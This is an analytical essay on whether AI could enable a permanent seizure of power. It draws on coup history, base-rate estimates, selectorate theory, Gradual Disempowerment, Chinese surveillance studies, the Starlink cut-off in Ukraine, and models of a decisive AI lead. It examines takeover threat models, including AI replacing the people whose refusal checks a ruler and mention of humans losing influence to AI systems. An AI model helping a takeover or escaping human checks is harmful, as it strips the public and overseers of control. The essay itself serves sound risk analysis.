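Luttwak defines a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. The active group can be tiny. *How to Seize a Country*, Time's review of his handbook, gives two examples. In Ghana, 500 of the army's 10,000 soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah, and in South Korea, 3,500 of the army's 600,000 men brought General Park Chung Hee to power.

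A few people can seize power, but only if a great many others do nothing. In Ghana 9,500 soldiers, or 95 percent of the army, didn't step in, and in South Korea 99.4 percent didn't. Some were probably waiting to see who would win, and others probably had no time to react. In *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, a later chapter of the handbook, Luttwak treats this neutrality as the plotters' main advantage and speed as the way to keep it. Civilians have to stay passive too. In 1917 the Russian railway workers' union helped defeat General Kornilov by refusing to run the trains that were to carry his troops to the capital.

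Part of Forethought's argument about AI is that if machines have replaced the 95 percent, a plotter no longer needs these bystanders to stay passive.

### Niger, 2023 and 2026

Niger has had a successful coup and a failed one within about three years, against the same background. In July 2023 the presidential guard, which General Abdourahamane Tchiani had led for twelve years, detained President Mohamed Bazoum in his palace. Soldiers then announced on television that they had taken over. GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* reported that it wasn't clear at that point whether the rest of the military supported them. The army's command settled the question the next day by declaring its support, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. Tchiani then presented himself as head of state. West African governments threatened to use force to restore Bazoum but never did, and the French troops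 stationed in Niger did not intervene.

Tchiani's coup depended on the guards who held the president and the officers who went on television. It also depended on several other groups not intervening, any of which might have reversed the outcome. The army's command decided against a rescue, the units under it accepted that decision, and the neighbouring states and France stayed out.

On 29 August 2026 young soldiers from the front lines rebelled against Tchiani. Many were angry about their losses to Islamist militants, while the guard had the best equipment and the safest postings, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). They attacked an air base in the capital, Niamey, then moved towards the palace and the national broadcaster. *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026) reports that the loyalists won with help from Russia's Africa Corps,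 which Niger had asked to intervene. The fighting lasted for hours, and Algeria sent four fighter jets. State television showed the arrest of dozens of soldiers, most of them very young.

These soldiers needed the guard to stand aside and Niger's foreign allies to stay out, but the guard fought them, and Russia and Algeria intervened against them. The only armed bystanders known to have stayed neutral were the Italian troops in the city. The two events fit Singh's theory, since the guard commander could make his coup look finished and the young soldiers couldn't. They also fit the theory that force decides coups, because the guard had better weapons and already surrounded the president.

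Past seizures of power provide more evidence about permanence. In Niger, Tchiani had to fight for his position within about three years of taking it. In Burkina Faso, Ibrahim Traoré came to power in 2022 by overthrowing another officer who had himself seized power. Syria went through more than a dozen coups, by Luttwak's count, before the Assad family established itself in 1970. A ruler who takes a state with a few hundred soldiers remains at risk because other soldiers have seen that it can be done.

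### Dismantling checks from office

Scholars have traditionally regarded coups as the greatest threat to the survival of democracy (Marsteintredet and Malamud 2019). Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) finds that classic coups against democracies have become rarer, while a slower route, which she calls executive aggrandizement, has become more frequent. An elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time, usually by legal means such as a referendum, a new law on judges, or a friendly majority in parliament. No single step looks like a coup, and the leader can often point to a vote in favour of it.

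V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to score how democratic each state is. In *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg use its data to attribute about 70 percent of the democratic declines in the wave that began in the 1990s to leaders who came to power legally and then eroded democracy from office. In *How democracies prevail* (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues count 59 sustained declines in democracies since 1993, 36 of which ended in democratic breakdown.

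An AI-enabled takeover by a head of government would probably look more like these cases than like Niger. The leader starts with a legal claim to obedience and does not need secrecy. But aggrandizement takes years, and it needs legislators to vote for the changes, judges to accept them and police to enforce them. It usually leaves elections in place, so voters sometimes undo it. Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023, eight years after it came to power and began to remake the courts.

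### Would anyone try?

The historical record is most relevant to the premise that someone in a position to seize power would try. The 491 attempts worldwide took place over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. Some people tried despite poor odds. Officers outside the political elite made 286 of the 477 attempts that Albrecht and colleagues recorded. They risked prison or execution, and 71 percent of their attempts failed.

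The typical insider, however, never attempts a coup. Insiders made the other 191 attempts, over roughly 11,000 country-years. If each country had ten people senior enough to lead such a coup, that is about one attempt for every 600 years served in such a position. Ten is a guess, and a larger number would make the rate lower. A particular general or chief executive is therefore unlikely to attempt a takeover, though small chances add up across many people and years.

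It would be more useful to know how often people try to seize power when they clearly have the opportunity. Presidential term limits come close to testing this, because every president who reaches the last permitted term faces the same situation. Mila Versteeg and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), found that about a third of the presidents who had reached that point since 2000 tried to stay in office. Staying for another term is much less drastic than abolishing elections, so attempts at dictatorship are probably less common. A third is still a large share, and all of these presidents had won office under the rules they then tried to get around.

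For generations, generals in established democracies have had enough troops to occupy their capitals, and almost none has tried. They may believe in democracy, or they may know that their soldiers would refuse. The first reason would still restrain a general with an obedient robot army, but the second would not. The historical record can't show which reason has restrained generals so far, because none has ever been sure that the troops would obey.

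Past seizures of power provide even less evidence about company executives. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, shows that soldiers led most coups and civilians only a small number. Civilians may lead few coups because they seldom have an army, which is a simpler explanation than that they seldom want to seize power.

### A base rate for one democracy

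The base rate for a coup in one democracy over the next ten years depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. One option is every country since 1950, for which Powell and Thyne's list has 245 successful coups in about 12,000 country-years, or about 2 percent a year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one coup in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

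Another option is to use Europe as a rough stand-in for established democracies. It had four successful seizures of power between 1950 and 2017 across an average of about 30 countries, or 4 in about 2,000 country-years. That is 0.2 percent a year, or 2 percent over ten years. The choice of comparison group therefore changes the estimate for the same democracy by a factor of more than nine.

Neither class is clearly right. The worldwide figure mixes very different countries, and eleven of them, led by Bolivia with 23, account for almost a third of all attempts. It also includes the decades when coups were common. Since 2000 there have been three attempts a year, half of them successful, and using only those years lowers the ten-year figure to about 8 percent. The European figure rests on four events, so one more or one fewer would change it by a quarter, and a good part of the continent was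 under communist rule for much of the period.

The rate also depends on which events one counts. Boese and colleagues count 36 democratic breakdowns, which is around 1.5 percent a year with about 90 democracies in the world at a time.

| Reference class | Event | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, 1950–2024 | Successful coup | 2% | 19% |
| Europe, 1950–2017 | Successful coup | 0.2% | 2% |
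| Democracies, 1993–2019 | Breakdown by any route | 1.5% | 14% |

For a rich democracy with no history of coups, 2 percent is the most defensible of these starting estimates for the chance of a coup, and it may still be too high. The 14 percent figure covers many young and poor democracies, and many of the breakdowns V-Dem counts are flawed democracies turning into autocracies that still hold elections. It therefore measures a broader and milder event than an AI-enabled coup.

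### Whether AI makes the record irrelevant

People who take AI-enabled coups seriously can reply that these rates come from conditions that no longer hold. Coups rarely succeed in established democracies because soldiers and officials there expect one another to refuse to take part. That expectation would no longer protect against a coup if machines that simply obeyed did their jobs.

Sceptics can reasonably answer that every new technology invites the same exemption. Radio, television and the internet each gave plotters and governments new tools, and each could have justified discarding the earlier record. Luttwak taught his readers to seize the radio station, but by 2016 a president with a phone could defeat plotters who had seized a television station, so newer technology had made that tactic less useful. Throughout, coups still depended on whether soldiers followed. If naming a new invention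 were enough to set aside the base rate, people could give the claim any probability they liked.

The exemption should depend on whether the technology changes the step that produced the historical rate. Radio changed what officers heard, but the officers still decided what to do. Machines that replaced officers would take that decision away from them, which no earlier communication technology did. The proponents therefore have a better case than someone who made the same argument about television, provided that the machines do replace the officers and do obey. If people still have to repair the robots or guard the data centres, those people can still decide whether to cooperate, so the historical rate still partly applies.

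A reader can assign the exemption a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose the ordinary ten-year risk is 2 percent, and would rise to 30 percent if AI removed the need for human cooperation. If the chance of that happening within the decade is 10 percent, the overall risk is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the overall risk is 2.3 percent, and with a 50 percent chance it is 16 percent. Both the 30 percent and the chance that AI removes the need for cooperation have to come from evidence about AI, because no list of past coups contains either.

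## Whether AI can replace the people a ruler depends on

AI can remove a ruler's need for human cooperation only if it can replace soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and only if institutions allow it to. Political scientists studied why rulers need these people long before concerns about AI arose, and their answers give some idea of what would change if rulers no longer needed them.

### Why rulers need people

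Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. The coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military regime.

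A leader with $1 billion to spend on keeping supporters happy could give $1 million each to a coalition of 1,000, which would be worth more to them than any hospital or road. In a coalition of 10 million, the same money comes to $100 each, so the leader would do much better to spend it on a clean water supply worth $500 to each of them. Leaders with large coalitions therefore provide things that benefit everyone, even if they are no kinder than other leaders.

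A leader can also pay supporters less when they are easy to replace. A supporter who defects to a challenger has a chance of joining the new coalition roughly equal to the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, the pool from which its members are drawn. If the leader draws 1,000 people from a pool of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, and supporters stay loyal for little pay. If the pool is only 2,000, the chance is one in two, and the leader has to pay them more.

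On this theory, an army of robots is bad for the public because it shrinks the coalition the ruler depends on. But it doesn't necessarily make the ruler safe. If the army can't run without 30 engineers whom nobody else can replace, each of them can demand a lot in return for their help. The ruler stops depending on them only if AI can do their work too.

The statistical support for the theory is weaker than its logic. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reported that large coalitions are associated with better public services. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone replied in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the team had mishandled the overlap between large coalitions and democracy, and that correcting this removed much of the effect. The original team reran the tests and reported that coalition size still mattered for many outcomes. The dispute is hard to settle because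 almost every country with a large coalition is also a democracy.

The mass-army thesis is a similar argument about force. Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies become more equal when the state needs a larger share of the population to fight. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested part of this in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), using inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war led governments to tax large fortunes heavily, and little evidence that extending the vote did. This supports the idea that governments make concessions to people they need, although taxing the rich is not the same as sharing power.

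Other evidence counts against the thesis. Prussia and the Soviet Union raised enormous conscript armies without becoming democracies. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato studied army sizes in 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Yet the number of democracies more than doubled in the last quarter of the twentieth century, while mass armies were declining. This shouldn't have happened if democracy had depended mainly on the need for soldiers.

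Democracy may have survived in that period because states still needed workers. In *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads* (2019), Carles Boix credits the mass-production economy of the twentieth century with giving ordinary workers the wages and bargaining power that made democracy stable. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) suggests that fear of revolt also mattered. They found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to widen the vote when revolutions had broken out in neighbouring countries. If that fear was the main reason governments shared power, automating policing threatens popular power more directly than automating factories does.

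### The argument that AI removes the check

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, base a prediction on this history. They argue that economies and states serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and thought, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, even if nobody plans it. Kulveit and colleagues mostly fear that people as a whole will lose influence, possibly to AI systems rather than to other people, but a ruler who did want more power would no longer face the same obstacles.

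They trace the effect on states through taxes, the security forces and the law. On taxes, they point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can neglect their citizens. Researchers have tested this comparison more thoroughly than any other part of the argument. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using 113 states from 1971 to 1997, that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on natural resources did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that had gone to foreign companies.

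Andersen and Ross's answer fits the AI argument fairly well, since it depends on who collected the money. But their finding concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so independence from taxpayers may keep a dictator in place without bringing down an established democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues also attribute mass schooling to states' need for capable citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. Her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) supports only part of this. She found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America expanded after civil wars, and argues that frightened elites wanted schools to teach obedience. On this account, states needed compliance from their citizens more than skill, and a government with an automated police force might have less reason to teach obedience.

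According to Kulveit and colleagues, security forces may overthrow a ruler who harms the population they come from, and individual soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. This step of the argument has the strongest theoretical support, because it follows almost directly from how coups have worked. Whether it is happening depends on whether machines have replaced the people who could refuse.

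The paper gives three reasons to expect governments to hand the work over to AI: competition with other states, lower costs, and the appeal of officials who don't build their own power bases. The third reason holds only if the AI obeys. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence.

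It seems quite possible that people would act before they lost their leverage. When AI does half of a country's work, a strike by the people doing the other half would still be crippling, so they would have years to bargain for protection. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the protections can create dependence. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they rely on a government that doesn't rely on them. This shows that redistribution alone isn't enough, but people might also demand other protections, such as a legal limit on how much of the army a government may automate.

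### Whether one centre could know enough

An older argument holds that nobody could run a society from the centre, even if everyone obeyed. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a delivery and which lorry is leaving half empty, but can't pass all of this to a planner in time. The people on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, which gives them some power.

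Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, ask whether AI weakens this argument. They model a headquarters and local managers, such as a café chain and its café managers. Each side invests effort that no contract can specify, and invests more when it expects a larger share of the proceeds. They ask whether the headquarters or the managers should own the cafés.

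Whether central or local ownership of the cafés is more efficient depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when the headquarters coordinates the cafés. The second, α, is the share of that effort's value, between 0 and 1, that the manager could realise alone. With two managers, and leaving out a term that is the same either way, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient once λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 if a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone.

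This result assumes that local knowledge can travel. If it stays in the manager's head, the model gives Hayek's answer, and the managers should own the cafés. The headquarters also has to be able to process what it receives. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α of a fifth, a headquarters that can handle only ten cafés needs an unrealistically high λ of about 12, while one that can handle all 100 needs a λ of about 1.2. AI favours centralisation in two ways, by turning know-how into data that can be moved and by raising K.

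Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support this with evidence from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent now. Much of that growth came before modern AI, and cheaper imports and buying power would also help large chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict what stronger AI will do.

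They also list reasons why decisions might stay local. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, laws may require a human decision, and a drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds, faster than a distant controller could. In the drone's case, though, a machine would make the local decision, so that kind of decentralisation gives no power back to people.

The problem Hayek describes is less of an obstacle to a dictator than to a planner. His argument explains why central control makes a country poorer, but North Korea's rulers have stayed in power in a very poor country for more than 70 years. A ruler with a small coalition needs only enough wealth to pay that coalition. The problem is more serious for a ruler who also has to keep up with richer states.

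### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurements come from China. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), matched almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in a database of news reports. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, the team looked at weather that normally brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won the contracts released about 49 percent more software over the following two years.

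These results are dated, because the last contracts are from 2019 and the technology has changed greatly since then. They are fairly good evidence that surveillance AI reduced protest in China. They don't show that the authorities needed fewer people, and Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance still relies on a vast network of police and informants.

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) comes closer to testing whether rulers neglect people they no longer need to please. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. Public security spending and arrests of political activists rose, and the provision of public goods fell. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents no longer has to buy off everyone. Selectorate theory and *Gradual Disempowerment* both predict this effect, which appeared with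 technology much cruder than today's. However, this is only one study, and China was already authoritarian.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest, and that elections in the importing countries then became less fair. The imports may not have caused the decline, since a government planning to rig an election also has reason to buy cameras.

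Governments can remove human judgement without advanced AI. From 2015 to 2019 Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple program to compare welfare claims with annual tax records, and sent out debt notices that officials would previously have checked. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before lawyers and judges outside the welfare department stopped it. Such cases are hard to count. The inventory that American civilian agencies published for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, but it doesn't show whether an official still makes the decision.

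Armies raise the same difficulty. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the report is right, people approved the strikes but often exercised very little judgment, which a count of human approvals would not show.

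### Ukraine and a single supplier

Ukraine fights one of the most drone-heavy wars in history, and in late 2026 many of its most important drones still needed human pilots. *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, a Reuters explainer, describes remote pilots steering mid-range attack drones onto moving trucks and trains. The pilots connect to the drones through Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

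Overnight on 13–14 October 2026, Starlink links on Ukrainian military drones began to cut out whenever the drones flew faster than about 100 miles per hour. The Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions* reports that Ukraine's forces received no warning and that some units cancelled missions. The limit ended on 24 October, but President Zelenskyy said in November that it was back, and by the end of that month it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied land, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026).

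The limit did serious but uneven damage. Before it, the mid-range drones had reportedly cut Russian road deliveries of fuel by 60 percent. UNIAN's *Сбои в работе Starshield лишают ВСУ ключевого преимущества для наступления* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, credits that campaign with a key role in halting Russia's advance during 2026. The institute also found that the limit was raising drone losses and forcing commanders to cancel missions. Interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered drones were also hampered. According to TechRadar, the limit barely affected ground units with stationary terminals and short-range drones on ordinary radio links.

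Nobody has publicly established who gave the order. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who trace it there, while The Wall Street Journal's sources say Musk ordered it personally. Musk says the American government controls Starshield, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the decision was up to SpaceX. On 24 October, Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of the civilian service by using it for strikes and that this loophole was now closed (WKYU, *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink*, 2026). A Ukrainian presidential adviser replied that civilian terminals in Ukraine cut out at 70 to 90 kilometres per hour and so couldn't guide such strikes (The Vanguard USA, *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return*, 2026).

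Congress has had little more success. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked Musk in a letter of 20 November whether SpaceX had acted alone or on an official's orders. Himes (2026) complains that the company has given no substantive response to earlier requests for a briefing. He has threatened to withhold money from what he calls "government systems that the government will not fully control". Mollman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* that nobody has yet restricted any funding and that it isn't clear Himes has the votes.

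Starshield is a communications network, not an AI system, so the episode is only indirect evidence about AI. It does establish that one company, or one government acting through it, can disable an important part of another country's army within hours. But a coup requires command of forces, and whoever gave the order could only stop the drones.

It also shows that automation can move a ruler's dependence from one group to another. Ukraine's mid-range campaign needed relatively few soldiers for the damage it did, but it depended on a supplier that had no duty to obey Ukraine's president. A would-be dictator who relied on such a supplier would give it the power to block the takeover. If the supplier were the plotter or the plotter's ally, it could use that power against the plotter's opponents. Reuters reports that even the Pentagon clashed with SpaceX earlier in 2026 over the price of satellite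 links for military drones.

The cut-off mattered so much because the drones needed their pilots. Drones that could find and choose targets alone would have lost far less when the link dropped. Ukraine and any other army that watched therefore have a new reason to remove human control from their drones.

### Observations that would settle the matter

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, which has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century, along with a separate share for AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A sharp fall in labour's share would show that employers need people less. It would support the political argument only if public services or civil rights then got worse. If several democracies maintained both through such a fall, that would be good evidence against the argument.

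| What to observe | Evidence for the premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes by officials | A ministry keeps up its normal work through a long walkout | Its work stops within days |
| Security forces | States with the most AI policing cut police and informants, and protest stays low | They keep hiring |
| Public spending | Xu's result recurs in other countries, democracies included | It appears only in China |
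| Human approval of force | Armies drop it, or reduce it to seconds, under wartime pressure | Officers regularly overrule the machine |

The most direct measure is the smallest crew that could keep a given force working while everyone else refused to help. Suppose a force of 1,000 drones needs one pilot per drone, 200 mechanics and 20 network engineers, for a crew of 1,220. If AI lets one person supervise 100 drones, the force needs only 10 pilots and the crew falls to 230. Better piloting software could remove at most those 10 pilots, because the other 220 people are mechanics and engineers.

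The number of people needed also depends on how long the force has to work. It could probably manage for a day without its mechanics, so 30 people might be enough to carry out a coup, but keeping the new ruler in power could still take hundreds of willing people. Ghana, where 500 soldiers were enough, isn't a comparable case because the rest of the army stood aside instead of actively refusing.

Studies should also compare the smallest crew that can run a force with the smallest group that could stop it. In Ukraine's case, the second group may have been one person. If 30 people can run a force but any one of several suppliers can switch it off, the force is much less useful to a dictator than the crew size alone suggests. Armies could measure both numbers now by sending home everyone outside a small crew and counting the days until the force stopped working.

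## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

A ruler whose army needs only 30 people still has to worry about rivals who may have similar armies, so decisive control requires a large enough lead over them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme version of such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

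Being ahead in AI is a much weaker condition than having a decisive lead. A company could have the best model for ten years without being able to defeat anyone, because winning also takes weapons, factories and allies, and rivals with slightly worse AI can still defend themselves. Staying in control, which the permanence premise requires, is even harder than winning. Testers can measure who is ahead, but claims that anyone could win or keep control afterwards rest mostly on argument.

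### How a lead of months could grow

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She worries that a gap of that size could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. If research went twelve times faster, a company four months ahead would have a lead equal to four years of progress at the old pace. Four years separated the barely coherent GPT-2 from GPT-4, which could answer questions fluently on almost any subject.

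Cotra sees a good chance that such a company would soon have AI that neither ordinary institutions nor other companies' AI could defend against. Software developers already need AI to find and fix the flaws that AI discovers, and she expects defence against propaganda and drones to go the same way. If only one company's AI were good enough, the police and the army would depend on a company they might need protection from. Her argument then follows Forethought's, through AI loyal to the chief executive or through exclusive access. She says all of this depends on how quickly AI improves once it does the research.

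The lead keeps growing if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find. An equation that economists use for research in general makes this precise. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given stock of computers can do with it, and let C be the computing capacity. If AI does all the research, then

growth rate of S = k × (C × S)^p ÷ S^q = k × C^p × S^(p − q)

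Here k is a constant and C × S is the total research effort. p measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. q measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of computers, growth speeds up if p > q and slows down if p < q.

If p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, each doubling of S takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, a follower four months behind is just starting when the leader finishes it, so the leader's software is twice as good. About nine months later, the leader has completed six doublings and the follower three, so the leader's software is eight times as good. If p and q are swapped, each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before, and the leader's advantage shrinks from twofold to about 1.5 times within a year.

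Nobody knows the real values of p and q. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho estimated the ratio of p to q for several kinds of software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). Their estimate was below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition.

A lead could also grow for a while with p below q. When AI first takes over from human researchers, total research effort rises sharply, and the leader gets this increase first. If progress then slows or reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches the same level a few months later. In that case, the leader has those few months to do something irreversible, and it loses its advantage if it doesn't.

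### What could slow the leader down

The example kept the number of computers fixed, which may be its mistake. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on scarce chips, so a million extra AI researchers might only lengthen the wait for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their results are weak evidence either way. Extra research labour could make up for a shortage of chips in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

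Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that research can also go only as fast as its slowest stage. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes only ten times faster. They work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and expect competition to remove this limit. Anthropic has reported that its Claude models spend about 80 percent of their working sessions waiting for human input. Those sessions would run five times as fast without the waiting, so keeping people involved slows the work more as the AI gets better.

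Physical production is harder to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade, with the biggest gains in fields like mathematics and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. Weapons development is one of the slower fields, because weapons must be built, tested and produced in large numbers.

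However, opponents can't count on that delay, since governments might be even slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. If a country's courts and legislature needed two years to respond, they could lose to a company that took one year to build its weapons.

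### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A leader might not need to fight at all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay by Tom Davidson, considers economic growth as a route to a decisive strategic advantage. Today the output of large economies grows roughly exponentially, so a bigger economy stays bigger by the same factor. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Davidson models this by making the growth rate proportional to output, which gives

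Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one country has 60 percent of world output and starts out growing at 3 percent a year. Everyone else forms a bloc with the other 40 percent, which starts out at 2 percent. After 30 years the country produces 86 percent of world output, and after 33 years 98 percent.

The leader must start with more than half of world output, the threshold Hadshar also gives, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that threshold, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

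No country makes everything it needs, and chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of total output unchanged. He argues that a leader whose economy doubled every year or every week would recover quickly, so the loss might seem small. This argument works only if growth is already that fast. At today's growth rates, losing two-thirds of output would be far worse than the Great Depression.

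Davidson is most persuaded by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover it, while everyone else can buy a robot and take it apart, hire people who understand it, or train their own AI on the answers of a model the leader sells. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would have strong reasons to sell their AI abroad and have the robots built there. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this, by extending today's limits on chip exports. A small group that had already taken over the government could also do it, since it could block trade that a democracy would want.

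One reader, commenting on a LessWrong copy of Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, expects copying to become much harder once AI does the research, because human employees, and any spies among them, would no longer know the important secrets. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That is a demanding condition, and Davidson's essay leaves out military intervention. Several possible rivals have nuclear weapons, and a government that expected to become irrelevant would have a reason to threaten to use them while it still could.

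### How large the leads are now

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which companies sell access to, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures how long before its release a closed model first scored as well. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most of these lags are between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release. By 3 December 2026 its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

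The measured size of a lead depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. The longer estimate is probably more accurate, because developers can train for a public test.

The lag in months has been shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But AI has also been improving faster. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put Moonshot's earlier model about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now". Pistillo and colleagues cite a finding by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at around twice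 their rate in 2024 and most of 2025. If that applies to all the leaders, a lag of five and a half months in 2026 equals 11 months of progress at the earlier pace, compared with a lag of about eight months in 2025. The gap in capability may therefore have grown by over a third.

Another estimate suggests that the followers are catching up. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the non-profit that is behind the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. The report uses METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It puts the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months and finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, not everyone who can download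 an open model can run it. The recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips.

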